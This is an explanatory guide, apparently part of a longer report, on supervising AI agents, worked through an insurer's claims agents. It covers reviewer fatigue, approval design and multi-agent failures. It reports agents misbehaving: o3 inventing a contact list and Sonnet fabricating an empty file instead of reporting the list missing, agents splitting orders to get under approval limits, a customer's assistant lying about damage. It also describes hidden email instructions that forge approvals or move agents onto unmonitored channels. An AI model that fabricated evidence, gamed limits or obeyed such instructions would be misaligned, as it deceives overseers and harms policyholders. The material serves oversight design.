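| Start | A handler opens the claim and starts the agent | The email starts the agent at 2 a.m. |
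| Unclear instructions | The agent asks the handler whether the stains rule out a sudden leak | The agent follows a written rule: if the cause is in doubt, request the plumber's invoice |
| Approval | The handler decides before the agent pays or refuses | The agent decides, unless a rule sends the claim to a queue |
| Nobody answers | The agent waits, and so does the policyholder | After a deadline, the claim goes to a second handler, and no money leaves in the meantime |
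| Errors | The handler may notice them in time | A complaint, an alert or a later check reveals them |
| Stopping the agent | The handler, at once | The person on call, after an alert |
| Later review | A colleague checks some of the handler's decisions | Staff check a sample of payments and refusals |

The plumber's invoice in a water damage claim reads "hose split; older staining from previous leak". An experienced handler would probably understand that the stains are unrelated to the claim, and pay. An agent working alone might take "previous leak" as proof of a slow leak and refuse the claim. Nobody at the insurer would see the refusal until the policyholder complained. The insurer's payment limits would not catch the mistake, because they only restrict payouts. Wrong refusals need a separate safeguard, such as requiring a handler to confirm every refusal.

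Supervision gives the handler a chance to catch the agent's mistake but doesn't guarantee that he will. If the agent wrongly recommended refusing a claim and the handler had forty more waiting, he might well approve the refusal.

### How people supervise agents

The largest body of data on this comes from coding. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

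Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but are moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Most interruptions were for reasons other than safety. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

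Most unattended work was short, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The agent stopped on its own to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation, so a deployer should not count on an agent to ask before it does something risky.

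Agents had less human supervision on harder tasks. Among actions that developers' own agents took through Anthropic's API, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on complex tasks. A Claude model classified the actions and tended to overestimate human involvement. The study covers one company's models and mostly software work, where a program can often test the result. Supervision habits have probably changed since the study, because Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans in August.

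Smaller studies also describe partial attention. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers described spot-checking rather than full review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the user saw a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files.

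### Why reviewers miss errors

People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed all the visible checks. In the first round, participants fixed 27.8% of these defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

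In 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, participants did some checking beyond what the study required, but in 23 of those they only did something generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its code. In five others they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it. A claims handler would make a comparable mistake by opening the photograph, seeing a wet floor and approving the payment without checking what it showed against the policy's wording.

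Human review becomes less reliable with repeated approvals. In Anthropic's study of testers approving commands, the testers caught about 17% of the dangerous ones early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. Attackers may also tire reviewers on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Google DeepMind work that anticipates such attacks.

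People check more carefully after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious one. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence at most.

The third problem, loss of skill, develops more slowly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) builds on Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less ready they are when it fails. Handlers who spend two years only approving small claims may forget how to recognise a slow leak. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", but their evidence for lasting harm comes largely from other uses of AI and automation, including essay writing, so the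 size of the effect on people who supervise agents is unknown.

Expertise in the work itself seems to matter. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An insurer should therefore choose reviewers who know claims, even if they have never used an agent. It also has to keep them in practice, and Reid and colleagues recommend reserving a share of decisions for people. If handlers settled 5% of small claims from scratch, at 15 minutes each, this would take 250 hours and cost about €10,000 a year. The insurer would also get human decisions to compare with the agent's.

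### What an approval request should show

Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an allowed recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the full rows.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used cases like this to compare four kinds of request. Each of 80 volunteers saw one kind and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

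| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers clearly approved fewer unsafe actions when they had more information, but they also took longer and refused slightly more safe actions. The advantage of the consequence statement over the full log is less certain. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on several linked steps, the statement did no better than the full log, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each.

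Hossain and colleagues say a request should quote the original restriction, give the exact action, state its combined effect and link each statement to the evidence. For the kitchen floor claim, the request might read: "Refuse €420. The policy excludes slow leaks. The invoice reports a split hose and attributes the stains to a previous leak." A handler could see from this that the refusal is wrong. The facts should come from the systems' records, not from the agent's description.

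The handler also needs more choices than yes or no. According to the Singapore Consensus, Amazon's Bedrock Agents has one kind of request for simple confirmation and another that lets a person change the details or add context first. For a few claims a day, the insurer could have handlers record their own decision before they see the agent's, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. This takes longer, but it stops the agent's answer from influencing theirs.

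### How many reviewers an agent needs

The number of reviewers follows from four quantities:

Reviewers = agents × actions per hour × share escalated × minutes per decision ÷ 60

If three agents each take 200 actions an hour and 5% of the actions need a person's decision, reviewers must make 30 decisions an hour. At four minutes each, those decisions take 120 minutes, which is full-time work for two reviewers. Ten agents would produce 100 decisions an hour, or 400 minutes of work, and need seven reviewers.

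Two reviewers would have no spare time. If one left for an hour, 15 decisions would pile up and the pair would never catch up. If reviewers spent at most 80% of their time on decisions, the three agents would need three reviewers and the ten agents nine. Four minutes per decision may also be too little. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. At 10.8 minutes per decision, three agents would need six reviewers even if the reviewers spent all their time on decisions.

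Reviewers can tire even when the queue is fully staffed. Anthropic's testers had become much less careful by their fiftieth prompt. A reviewer who spends four minutes on each decision reaches the fiftieth after three hours and twenty minutes. However, the testers were reviewing short coding prompts, so their results may be a poor guide to longer reviews.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule the agent. If the load exceeds the maximum, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Many deployers will be tempted to let reviewers speed up instead, which keeps waiting times down but makes the checks worse.

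### Working without a person present

Before an agent operates autonomously, the organisation has to decide which actions it can take without human review. Reid and colleagues propose letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence ones to a person. The claims agent can therefore request a photograph without review, and can make a €300 payment after the one-day hold. A refusal, or a payment to an account that changed last week, goes to the review queue.

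People find it hard to make such decisions in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had some participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the simulated agent later asked permission for actions outside its task, these participants approved 67% of the actions. The head of home claims should therefore use "allow" or "never" for as many cases as possible, and reserve "ask" for cases where a handler will have something to add.

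Each request in the queue needs a deadline and a safe default if nobody responds in time. The system can release an ordinary payment after its one-day hold if nobody objects, but it must keep holding a payment that a rule has flagged. Holding a flagged payment forever isn't safe either, because an honest policyholder may need the money. After a day, the claim could pass to a second handler, and the policyholder could get a message explaining the delay.

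Long tasks also need checkpoints, because an early mistake can spoil later steps. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checkpoints where they save the most time, weighing time spent on interruptions against time spent redoing work. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with these checkpoints than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The study did not measure safety. For a complicated insurance claim, a natural checkpoint is the decision on whether the policy covers the damage, before the agent collects repair quotes.

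Budgets stop an agent that is making no progress. Besides its payment limits, the claims agent could be limited to 20 turns per claim, after which a handler takes over. Alerts should be rare enough that the person on call reads them. A sudden rise in the daily total should trigger an alert, but a single late photograph should not.

Staff also need to check a sample of finished work. A random 5% of small payments would be 1,000 a year, or about three a day. If 1% of payments are wrong, the sample should contain about ten errors, enough to estimate the error rate roughly. The insurer could separately check payments just below €500 or to new accounts. This would be better for finding fraud but would not measure the agent's overall error rate.

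People who check an agent's finished work can miss its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. Participants who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and it left them more confident when they missed an error. Whoever checks the sample should therefore decide each claim from the email and the policy before reading the agent's reasoning.

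### Whether to approve every action

When a reviewer must approve every action, no filter can let a dangerous one through unreviewed. Attackers can learn what a filter ignores. For example, if nobody reviews payments below €100, fraudsters will eventually submit claims for €95.

Yan's experiment offers some support. In it, 113 participants supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the agent's task. Participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. A second group, which saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged, blocked 53.9%. A third group, which set its own rules in advance, blocked about 40%. The small gap between the first two groups is weak evidence either way. The model had also flagged all seven actions that went beyond the task, and a real filter would miss some.

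The opposing argument is that human reviewers have limited attention. Anthropic argues against laws that require approval of every action, which it says "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It has an interest in this view because it sells agents that work better with fewer interruptions. The Singapore Consensus reports that Microsoft, which also sells agents, takes a similar position.

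*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. Dangerous actions got through least often, 42% of the time, when the reviewer saw 64% of all actions. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, and nobody has yet measured how accuracy declines in people who review agents.

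Differences in the number of prompts help reconcile the experiments. Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions, too few to tire most people, while Anthropic's testers did worst after 50. A handler who approved all five steps of every claim would reach her fiftieth request on the tenth claim of the day. If she approved only payments, about 55 a day, she would reach it near the end of the day.

Anthropic's results also show that asking people for approval less often has limited benefit. Its testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had much time to tire. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that automated checks are better than constant approval requests, but points out that auto mode also misses some dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the mode's defences against planted instructions.

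For a long stream of routine actions, the evidence favours fewer and better reviews, plus a random sample so that every kind of payment has some chance of being checked. A person should still approve each action that is rare and impossible to undo. For actions in between, the insurer can calculate whether filtering or reviewing everything would stop more bad payments. If a filter sends 80% of bad payments to handlers, and handlers catch 70% of those, together they stop 56% (0.8 × 0.7). Reviewing everything is safer only if handlers with a full queue would catch more than 56% of bad payments.

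### Testing the reviewers

The insurer can measure those catch rates by planting errors. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and ways of failing need direct tests. Reid and colleagues recommend adding known bad outputs to the approval queue and comparing what reviewers catch under a normal workload with what they catch when given plenty of time. Reviewers who do well only with plenty of time have too much work, while those who do badly both times need better information or more training.

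For the claims agent, the test team could plant one bad claim each working day, based on real past errors and frauds. The payment system has to recognise each planted claim and block its payment, whatever the handler decides. The team should also plant honest claims that look odd, to see whether handlers reject too many honest claims.

A month of tests gives only a rough estimate of how often handlers catch errors. If they catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be from about 58% to 92%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. The tests also make errors more common than usual, which may make handlers more alert. A handler who checks 55 payments a day, 1% of them wrong, would normally see a bad payment about every other day, and the tests add one a day.

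The insurer can also use planted errors to correct the error rate measured in the pilot. If handlers find 15 wrong payments among 1,500, the measured rate is 1%. But if they catch only 80% of planted errors, they have probably missed about four real ones too, and the true rate is closer to 1.25%. At a catch rate of 50%, it would be 2%, twice the rate in the insurer's loss estimate. The correction works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

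Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job well. They suggest using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Feedback may also help. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their first-round results, the share of hidden defects the participants fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, although practice may explain part of the increase.

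### Raising autonomy and lowering it again

The insurer can widen the claims agent's powers in steps and set the evidence for each step before it starts:

| Step | What the agent does alone | Evidence for the next step | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepares payments and refusals, and a handler releases each one | 1,500 payments with a corrected error rate below 2%; handlers catch at least 70% of planted errors | Does not apply |
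| 2 | Pays up to €100 after a one-day hold | At most 12 wrong among the first 1,000 payments; a successful shutdown drill | Any payment past a limit, an error rate above 2% or a new model |
| 3 | Pays up to €500, at first with a daily limit of €20,000 | Renewal every six months | The same triggers, or a queue that handlers cannot clear |

The thresholds are judgements, and another insurer could reasonably choose stricter ones. Good results at €100 are weak evidence about fraud at €500, so the third step starts with a daily limit below the eventual €50,000.

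Fewer human corrections alone do not justify giving an agent more autonomy. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so the staff had some reason to intervene less. Without a separate measure of success, the same fall could mean that people had stopped checking the agent's work.

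Raising an agent's autonomy should take time and signed approval, but lowering it should be possible immediately and without approval. For example, if the supplier replaces the model, the payment system can return the agent to step 1 that night, and the approvers can discuss the change the next morning.

Lowering an agent's autonomy creates work for people at short notice. Putting the claims agent back on step 1 would add 55 payments a day to the handlers' queue, or more than four and a half hours of checks at five minutes each. During a January freeze, the handlers would already be busy, and the pressure to approve payments without reading them would be greatest. The insurer needs to either keep a trained handler in reserve or accept that claims will wait.

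## Risks that arise between agents

Suppose the insurer replaces its claims agent with three specialised agents that run on the same model:

| Agent | What it does | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Reads each email, asks for missing documents, passes on the claim | Claims mailbox |
| Coverage | Compares the claim with the policy and decides how much to pay | Policy database |
| Payment | Pays approved claims up to €500 and passes larger ones to staff | Payment system |

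The split improves security because the agent that reads strangers' emails can no longer pay anyone. But as Reid and colleagues write in their 2025 report, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." The three agents now depend on each other's messages, and a message can mislead its recipient even when every agent works as designed.

### Why separate ratings are not enough

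Suppose that each of the three agents makes a mistake on 1% of claims, that the mistakes are independent, that each one causes a wrong payment, and that no agent catches another's. The group then wrongly pays about 3% of claims (1 − 0.99³). On 20,000 claims at €300 each, the yearly cost of wrong payments rises from €60,000 to about €178,000, although each agent is as accurate as the single claims agent was. The real cost could be lower if the coverage agent notices some of the intake agent's mistakes, or higher if unclear messages cause mistakes that the coverage agent would not make alone. The insurer can only find the real cost by testing the three agents together.

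ARC gives a group of agents the tier of its riskiest member. Liu and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent can easily spread its effects to a low-risk one. This rule makes sense for the claims agents. The intake agent should not get lighter controls just because it cannot pay anyone, since its mistakes can still send money to the wrong people.

However, the rule gives the insurer no new information, because the single claims agent was already in Tier 3 and a group of three or thirty agents is also in Tier 3. ARC's checklist of additional risk factors includes a need for coordination between agents, but this factor affects only the recommended controls.

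The rule can also set the tier too low. Suppose the insurer uses two agents to pay its suppliers. A drafting agent writes payment requests, so it scores 2 on action authority for creating content. A reviewing agent scores 1 because it only recommends whether to accept them. Ordinary software then pays every request that the reviewing agent recommends. If neither agent scores 3 on another dimension, the pair is in Tier 2, even though together they can execute transactions without a person. A single agent with that power would be in Tier 3. The insurer can prevent this by also scoring the group as if it were one agent and using the higher result.

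### Misread handoffs

A policyholder has a repair bill of €480 and an excess of €150, the part of each claim she pays herself. The intake agent subtracts the excess and writes, "She is owed €330 for the pipe." The coverage agent mistakes €330 for the repair bill, subtracts the excess again and approves €180. Both agents' arithmetic is correct, so no software reports a fault.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied failures like this one by analysing seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. They found 14 failure modes in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes 42% of failures to specification problems, 37% to misalignment between agents and 21% to poor checking of the result. Reid and colleagues attribute roughly one in three to miscoordination, which includes agents failing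 to ask for clarification, withholding information, drifting from the task or acting against their own stated reasoning.

These are shares of failures, not of all tasks. If 3% of claims went wrong and miscoordination caused 37% of those failures, it would affect about 1% of claims. The final version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* draws on more than 1,600 annotated records of agents at work. But Cemri and colleagues used models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and tested them on coding, mathematics and general tasks.

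The share also depends on how researchers sort the failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because causes often interact. It examines only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often the same misunderstandings do no harm.

The main remedy is to replace free text with a structured form. The intake agent could fill in the claim number, the policy number, the date of the damage, the repair bill before the excess and a list of documents. Software would reject any form with an empty or badly formatted field. Reid and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a chatbot that asks a booking agent for a flight but leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the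 empty field stops the booking until the chatbot has asked the traveller for the airport.

A form standardizes the format of a message, but agents can still interpret its contents differently. In an example from the 2025 report, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning no longer about to fail. An agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean repaired and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout. A form with a "status" field would not have prevented this, because the field would have contained the same word. The insurer therefore needs a written definition of each field. It should also log how the receiving agent interpreted each form, since the form alone would not reveal this kind of mistake.

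### Mistakes that pass down the chain

If the intake agent reads a blurred invoice for €150 as €450, the coverage agent checks whether the policy covers a €450 repair, and the payment agent checks whether €450 is below the limit. The claim passes both checks because neither compares the amount with the invoice.

An error by one agent can carry through to the agents that follow, which Reid and colleagues call a cascading reliability failure. They cite an experiment by Barrak with a chain of a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Confidence can also grow along a chain. In one forecasting case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence,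 yet the chain produced a confident probability.

The insurer therefore needs a check that compares the proposed payment with the original email, invoice and policy, not with another agent's summary of them. This check brings back a risk that the split removed, because a checking agent that reads the email will also read any instruction hidden in it. For this reason, the checking agent should be able to hold a payment but not release or change it.

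Making the first agent more accurate helps because every later step depends on its output. Simple rules can catch some of the remaining errors. For example, software could compare the amount on the form with the total that a separate program reads from the invoice, and pass the claim to a handler if the two differ.

### A contact list that never existed

A false belief can also spread without any message. In AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, agents from several companies share a group chat and files. Each has its own computer, email and lasting memory. In mid-2025, four of them, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, were organising an event.

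Reid and colleagues report that o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file, named as an export of the 93-person mailing list, instead of reporting that the list was missing. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days while people repeatedly told them that the list did not exist, and Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox. Each agent had spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it.

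Using models from different companies did not prevent the failure. Labeling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it would have shown that Sonnet's file had no source. This is a single case with models from 2025, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. But the claims agents could easily repeat it. If the intake agent created an empty file called "plumber's report" as a placeholder, the coverage agent might treat the report as received. The insurer can prevent this by letting only the mailbox software add evidence to a claim file.

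### When agents agree on the wrong answer

The insurer could try to catch mistakes by running three coverage agents on each difficult claim and using the majority's decision. If each agent were wrong on 5% of these claims and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong on about 0.7%. But models tend to make similar mistakes, so the actual error rate would probably be higher.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of models on two public leaderboards:

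| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Reid and colleagues attribute the 60% figure to more than 350 models, but it comes from the 71 models on Helm. The figure for the larger leaderboard was lower, though it exceeded chance by a larger proportion.

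More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. Buying from a second supplier is therefore a fairly weak safeguard against shared errors.

The consequences can reach beyond one firm. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some homeowners could likewise struggle to get coverage if many insurers used similar models to decide whom to cover.

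To judge how much a second coverage agent would help, the insurer needs to know how often both agents are wrong on the same claim. The leaderboard figures measure only whether two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A claim is often a choice between paying and refusing, and then two wrong answers always match. Suppose each agent gets 50 of 1,000 past claims wrong. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be wrong on two or three claims. If they are both wrong on 30, each agent can reveal only 20 of the other's 50 mistakes.

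Agents can also persuade each other to make mistakes. Developers train models to be agreeable, which can lead an agent to adopt whatever view the others have expressed in a discussion. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes another case, in which agents criticised each other's forecasts and suppressed a correct minority view. Reid and colleagues also cite experiments in which a single persuasive, hostile agent cut a group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

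Blind voting prevents this kind of influence because each coverage agent records its decision before seeing the others. If a discussion follows, the software varies which agent goes first. The insurer could also instruct one agent to argue against the majority, and keep the discussion short, because false agreement tends to build up over several rounds. None of these measures corrects a blind spot that the agents share. If they all miss the same kind of forged invoice, they will all make the same wrong decision even when they vote blind.

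### Private information in the wrong message

Agents can disclose one customer's information to another even when no attacker is involved. Suppose two neighbours claim for damage from the same burst pipe, and the coverage agent handles both claims in one conversation. It tells the intake agent to offer the upstairs neighbour €400, "as for the downstairs flat, which is behind on its premiums". The intake agent copies the reason into its email, and the upstairs neighbour learns that the downstairs neighbour is behind on premiums.

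Most models learn from conversations with one user at a time, so they do not reliably keep track of who is allowed to know what. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim et al., 2023) tested this with 20 invented meetings. In each, three people discuss a secret about a colleague and make clear that the colleague must not find out. They also mention something everybody needs to know, such as a deadline. The colleague then joins the meeting, and afterwards a model writes a summary for everyone who attended.

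GPT-4 revealed a secret in 39% of its meeting summaries and ChatGPT in 57%, despite instructions to protect privacy. Over ten runs, GPT-4 leaked the secret at least once for 80% of the meetings. Telling the models to reason step by step did not help. An older model, InstructGPT, leaked the secret in only 9% of its summaries, but it left out information that everybody needed in 64%, so its low leakage rate does not show that it could distinguish the secret from the information it should share.

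The roughly 40% that Reid and colleagues quote from this study is not a reliable estimate for today's multi-agent systems, because Mireshghallah and colleagues tested models from 2023, one at a time, on only 20 transcripts. Newer models may do much better, but Reid and colleagues report that models get substantially worse at withholding information in long interactions, which short tests miss.

The surest control is to keep the information away from the agent. The coverage agent should start a new conversation for each claim and see only that claim's policy. It can return only an amount and a reason from a fixed list, so that it cannot add remarks about neighbours. When an email needs personal details, the agent can write a placeholder such as "account number", and ordinary software can fill in the value after checking that the recipient is allowed to see it. A filter on outgoing email is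 a useful last check, though it will miss secrets that do not look like an account number or a date of birth.

### Orders from an agent without authority

A hidden instruction in a stranger's email can cause the intake agent to add a line to its message to the payment agent: "The head of home claims has approved this. Pay today." The intake agent cannot make payments, but the payment agent can. If the payment agent obeys, this is the confused deputy problem again, between two agents. Language models are especially prone to it because they generally do not learn to check the authority behind an instruction.

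Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing the authority at each delegation. The coverage agent's approval could allow the payment agent only to pay up to €330 on one claim within an hour. The payment system should then authorise the payment again just before the money leaves. It would check that the approval exists in the insurer's own records, that the amount matches and that nobody has withdrawn the approval since, and it would not accept a message as proof.

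These checks would stop the forged note but not a false claim convincing enough for the coverage agent to approve, so the insurer still needs its limits on payments.

### Agents that outlive their parent

Some agents can start others. Suppose the coverage agent starts a helper for each large claim to collect repair quotes from plumbers. An employee notices a fault and shuts the coverage agent down, but eleven helpers keep emailing plumbers. Nobody is supervising the helpers, and some plumbers may mistake an email for a work order.

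Recursive shutdown means that stopping an agent also stops every agent it has started, and any agents those have started in turn. A parent that has crashed may be unable to send the signal, so the software that runs the agents should keep its own list of them and stop them itself. Time limits are a useful backup, because an agent set to expire after two hours will stop even if nobody remembers it exists. Reid and colleagues also suggest capping the number of agents running at once and the resources they use, which limits the damage if the other measures fail.

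### Agents with competing targets

Agents can also work against each other because their owner has given them conflicting goals. The 2025 report describes a retailer with one agent that keeps products in stock and another that limits the money tied up in unsold goods. When the stock agent orders more, the cash agent delays the orders, so the stock agent marks everything as critical. The cash agent then requires the finance director's approval for any order above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The retailer loses its bulk discounts and its stock levels become erratic, even though both agents are meeting their targets.

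The example is invented, but the insurer could easily recreate it by judging the intake agent on claims settled per day and the payment agent on money saved. The intake agent might split a €900 claim into two of €450, which would also get past the €500 limit. The insurer should give all three agents a shared target, such as the share of claims settled correctly, and use ordinary software to add up the payments for each incident.

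It can be hard to say which agent is to blame for such a result. Sometimes the records are incomplete, or they are complete but nobody can tell which step was decisive. In other cases no step was decisive, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better logs cannot solve that last problem, so Reid and colleagues advise deciding beforehand who is accountable. For the insurer, the simplest choice is to make the head of home claims accountable for the whole group.

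### Three governance tiers

All these failures can happen inside one company, which at least has the power to correct them. Reid and colleagues (2026) sort multi-agent systems into three tiers, based on the pair of interacting agents that shares the least governance. These tiers are separate from ARC's risk tiers.

| Governance tier | Who governs the agents | Why one agent might trust another | Example for the insurer |
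|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs all of them | The organisation knows where each agent came from | Its own intake, coverage and payment agents |
| Federated | Each organisation governs its own, under shared rules | The agreement binds every participant | A repair firm's booking agent, under a contract |
| Open environment | Nobody governs the whole | It can verify something about the other agent, or it has no reason to | An unknown agent that emails a claim |

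Each tier adds new risks to those of the previous one and leaves a single organisation with less control. An organisation moves a system into another tier by choosing where the agent operates and whom it deals with, not by adopting a more capable model. It may not realise that it has made this choice.

The insurer's system no longer belongs in the singular tier once a policyholder's assistant writes a claim, though the insurer might still place it there because it built the mailbox for people. If the policyholder has logged in and accepted terms that cover the use of agents, the system is federated. If an unidentified agent sends an ordinary email to the same mailbox, even on the same morning, the insurer is in an open environment.

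The insurer cannot reliably tell which emails come from agents. It could offer agents a separate channel, but nobody can force them to use it, and capable agents increasingly defeat the puzzles that websites use to check for humans. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the card issuer recognise that an agent made a purchase, but email has no equivalent. It is therefore safest to assume that any claim may come from an unknown agent.

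### What a customer's agent can do

A policyholder asks her AI assistant to get as much as possible for a damaged carpet. The assistant says that the carpet is beyond repair, although nobody has inspected it. She did not ask it to lie, but it decides at run time how to pursue her goal. It might also notice that the insurer never asks for receipts for claims below €100, and split her claim into smaller ones. People do these things too, but an assistant can try many versions of a claim with almost no effort, and thousands of customers may use the same assistant.

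Hostile instructions can also travel further, because an instruction hidden in one message can make each agent that reads it pass it on. Reid and colleagues cite a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that recorded 506 attempts to plant instructions within 72 hours. If a policyholder's assistant picked up such an instruction there, her next claim email could carry it to the intake agent. A check of her history would not reveal the attack, because she would be an honest customer with a genuine claim.

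One person can also use many agents to pose as many people. Security researchers could link Moltbook's more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. Most of those people may have had harmless reasons, but the figures show how easy it is to create new identities. Fake identities are less of a risk to the insurer than to a review site, because each payment needs a policy. They could still flood the mailbox or vouch for a nonexistent plumber.

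An outside agent may also try to move the insurer's agent off the channels that the insurer monitors. An email could ask the intake agent to continue the discussion on a messaging service, where no filter or log applies. In a demonstration, Zenity Labs researchers planted an instruction that made an agent set up a new chat connection and take messages from a bot they controlled. The intake agent should treat every link and address in an email as text and never connect to it.

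Agents can cause failures even when none of them is hostile. If one insurer cut its price slightly, thousands of shopping assistants might move their owners' policies there within an hour. The insurer might then raise its price in response, and they would all leave again. Each assistant would be doing its job, but together they would make the market unstable. Reid and colleagues compare this with the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading contributed to a temporary loss of about $1 trillion in the value of US shares.

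The insurer's pricing agent and its competitors' agents may also settle on high premiums without communicating, if they all learn that cutting prices leads the others to cut theirs. The insurer has little reason to look for this failure because it would profit from the higher premiums its customers pay. A regulator or marketplace operator that sees every firm's prices is better placed to find it.

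### The Agent2Agent protocol

The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, gives agents from different organisations a common way to communicate. Google released it in April 2025 and later handed it over to the Linux Foundation. The Model Context Protocol mainly connects an agent to its tools, while A2A connects it to other agents whose inner workings it cannot see. An exchange between the insurer's coverage agent and a repair firm's agent would go roughly like this:

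1. The repair firm publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its agent's skills, its address and how other agents must identify themselves.
2. The coverage agent reads the card and sends a task, such as a request for a quote.
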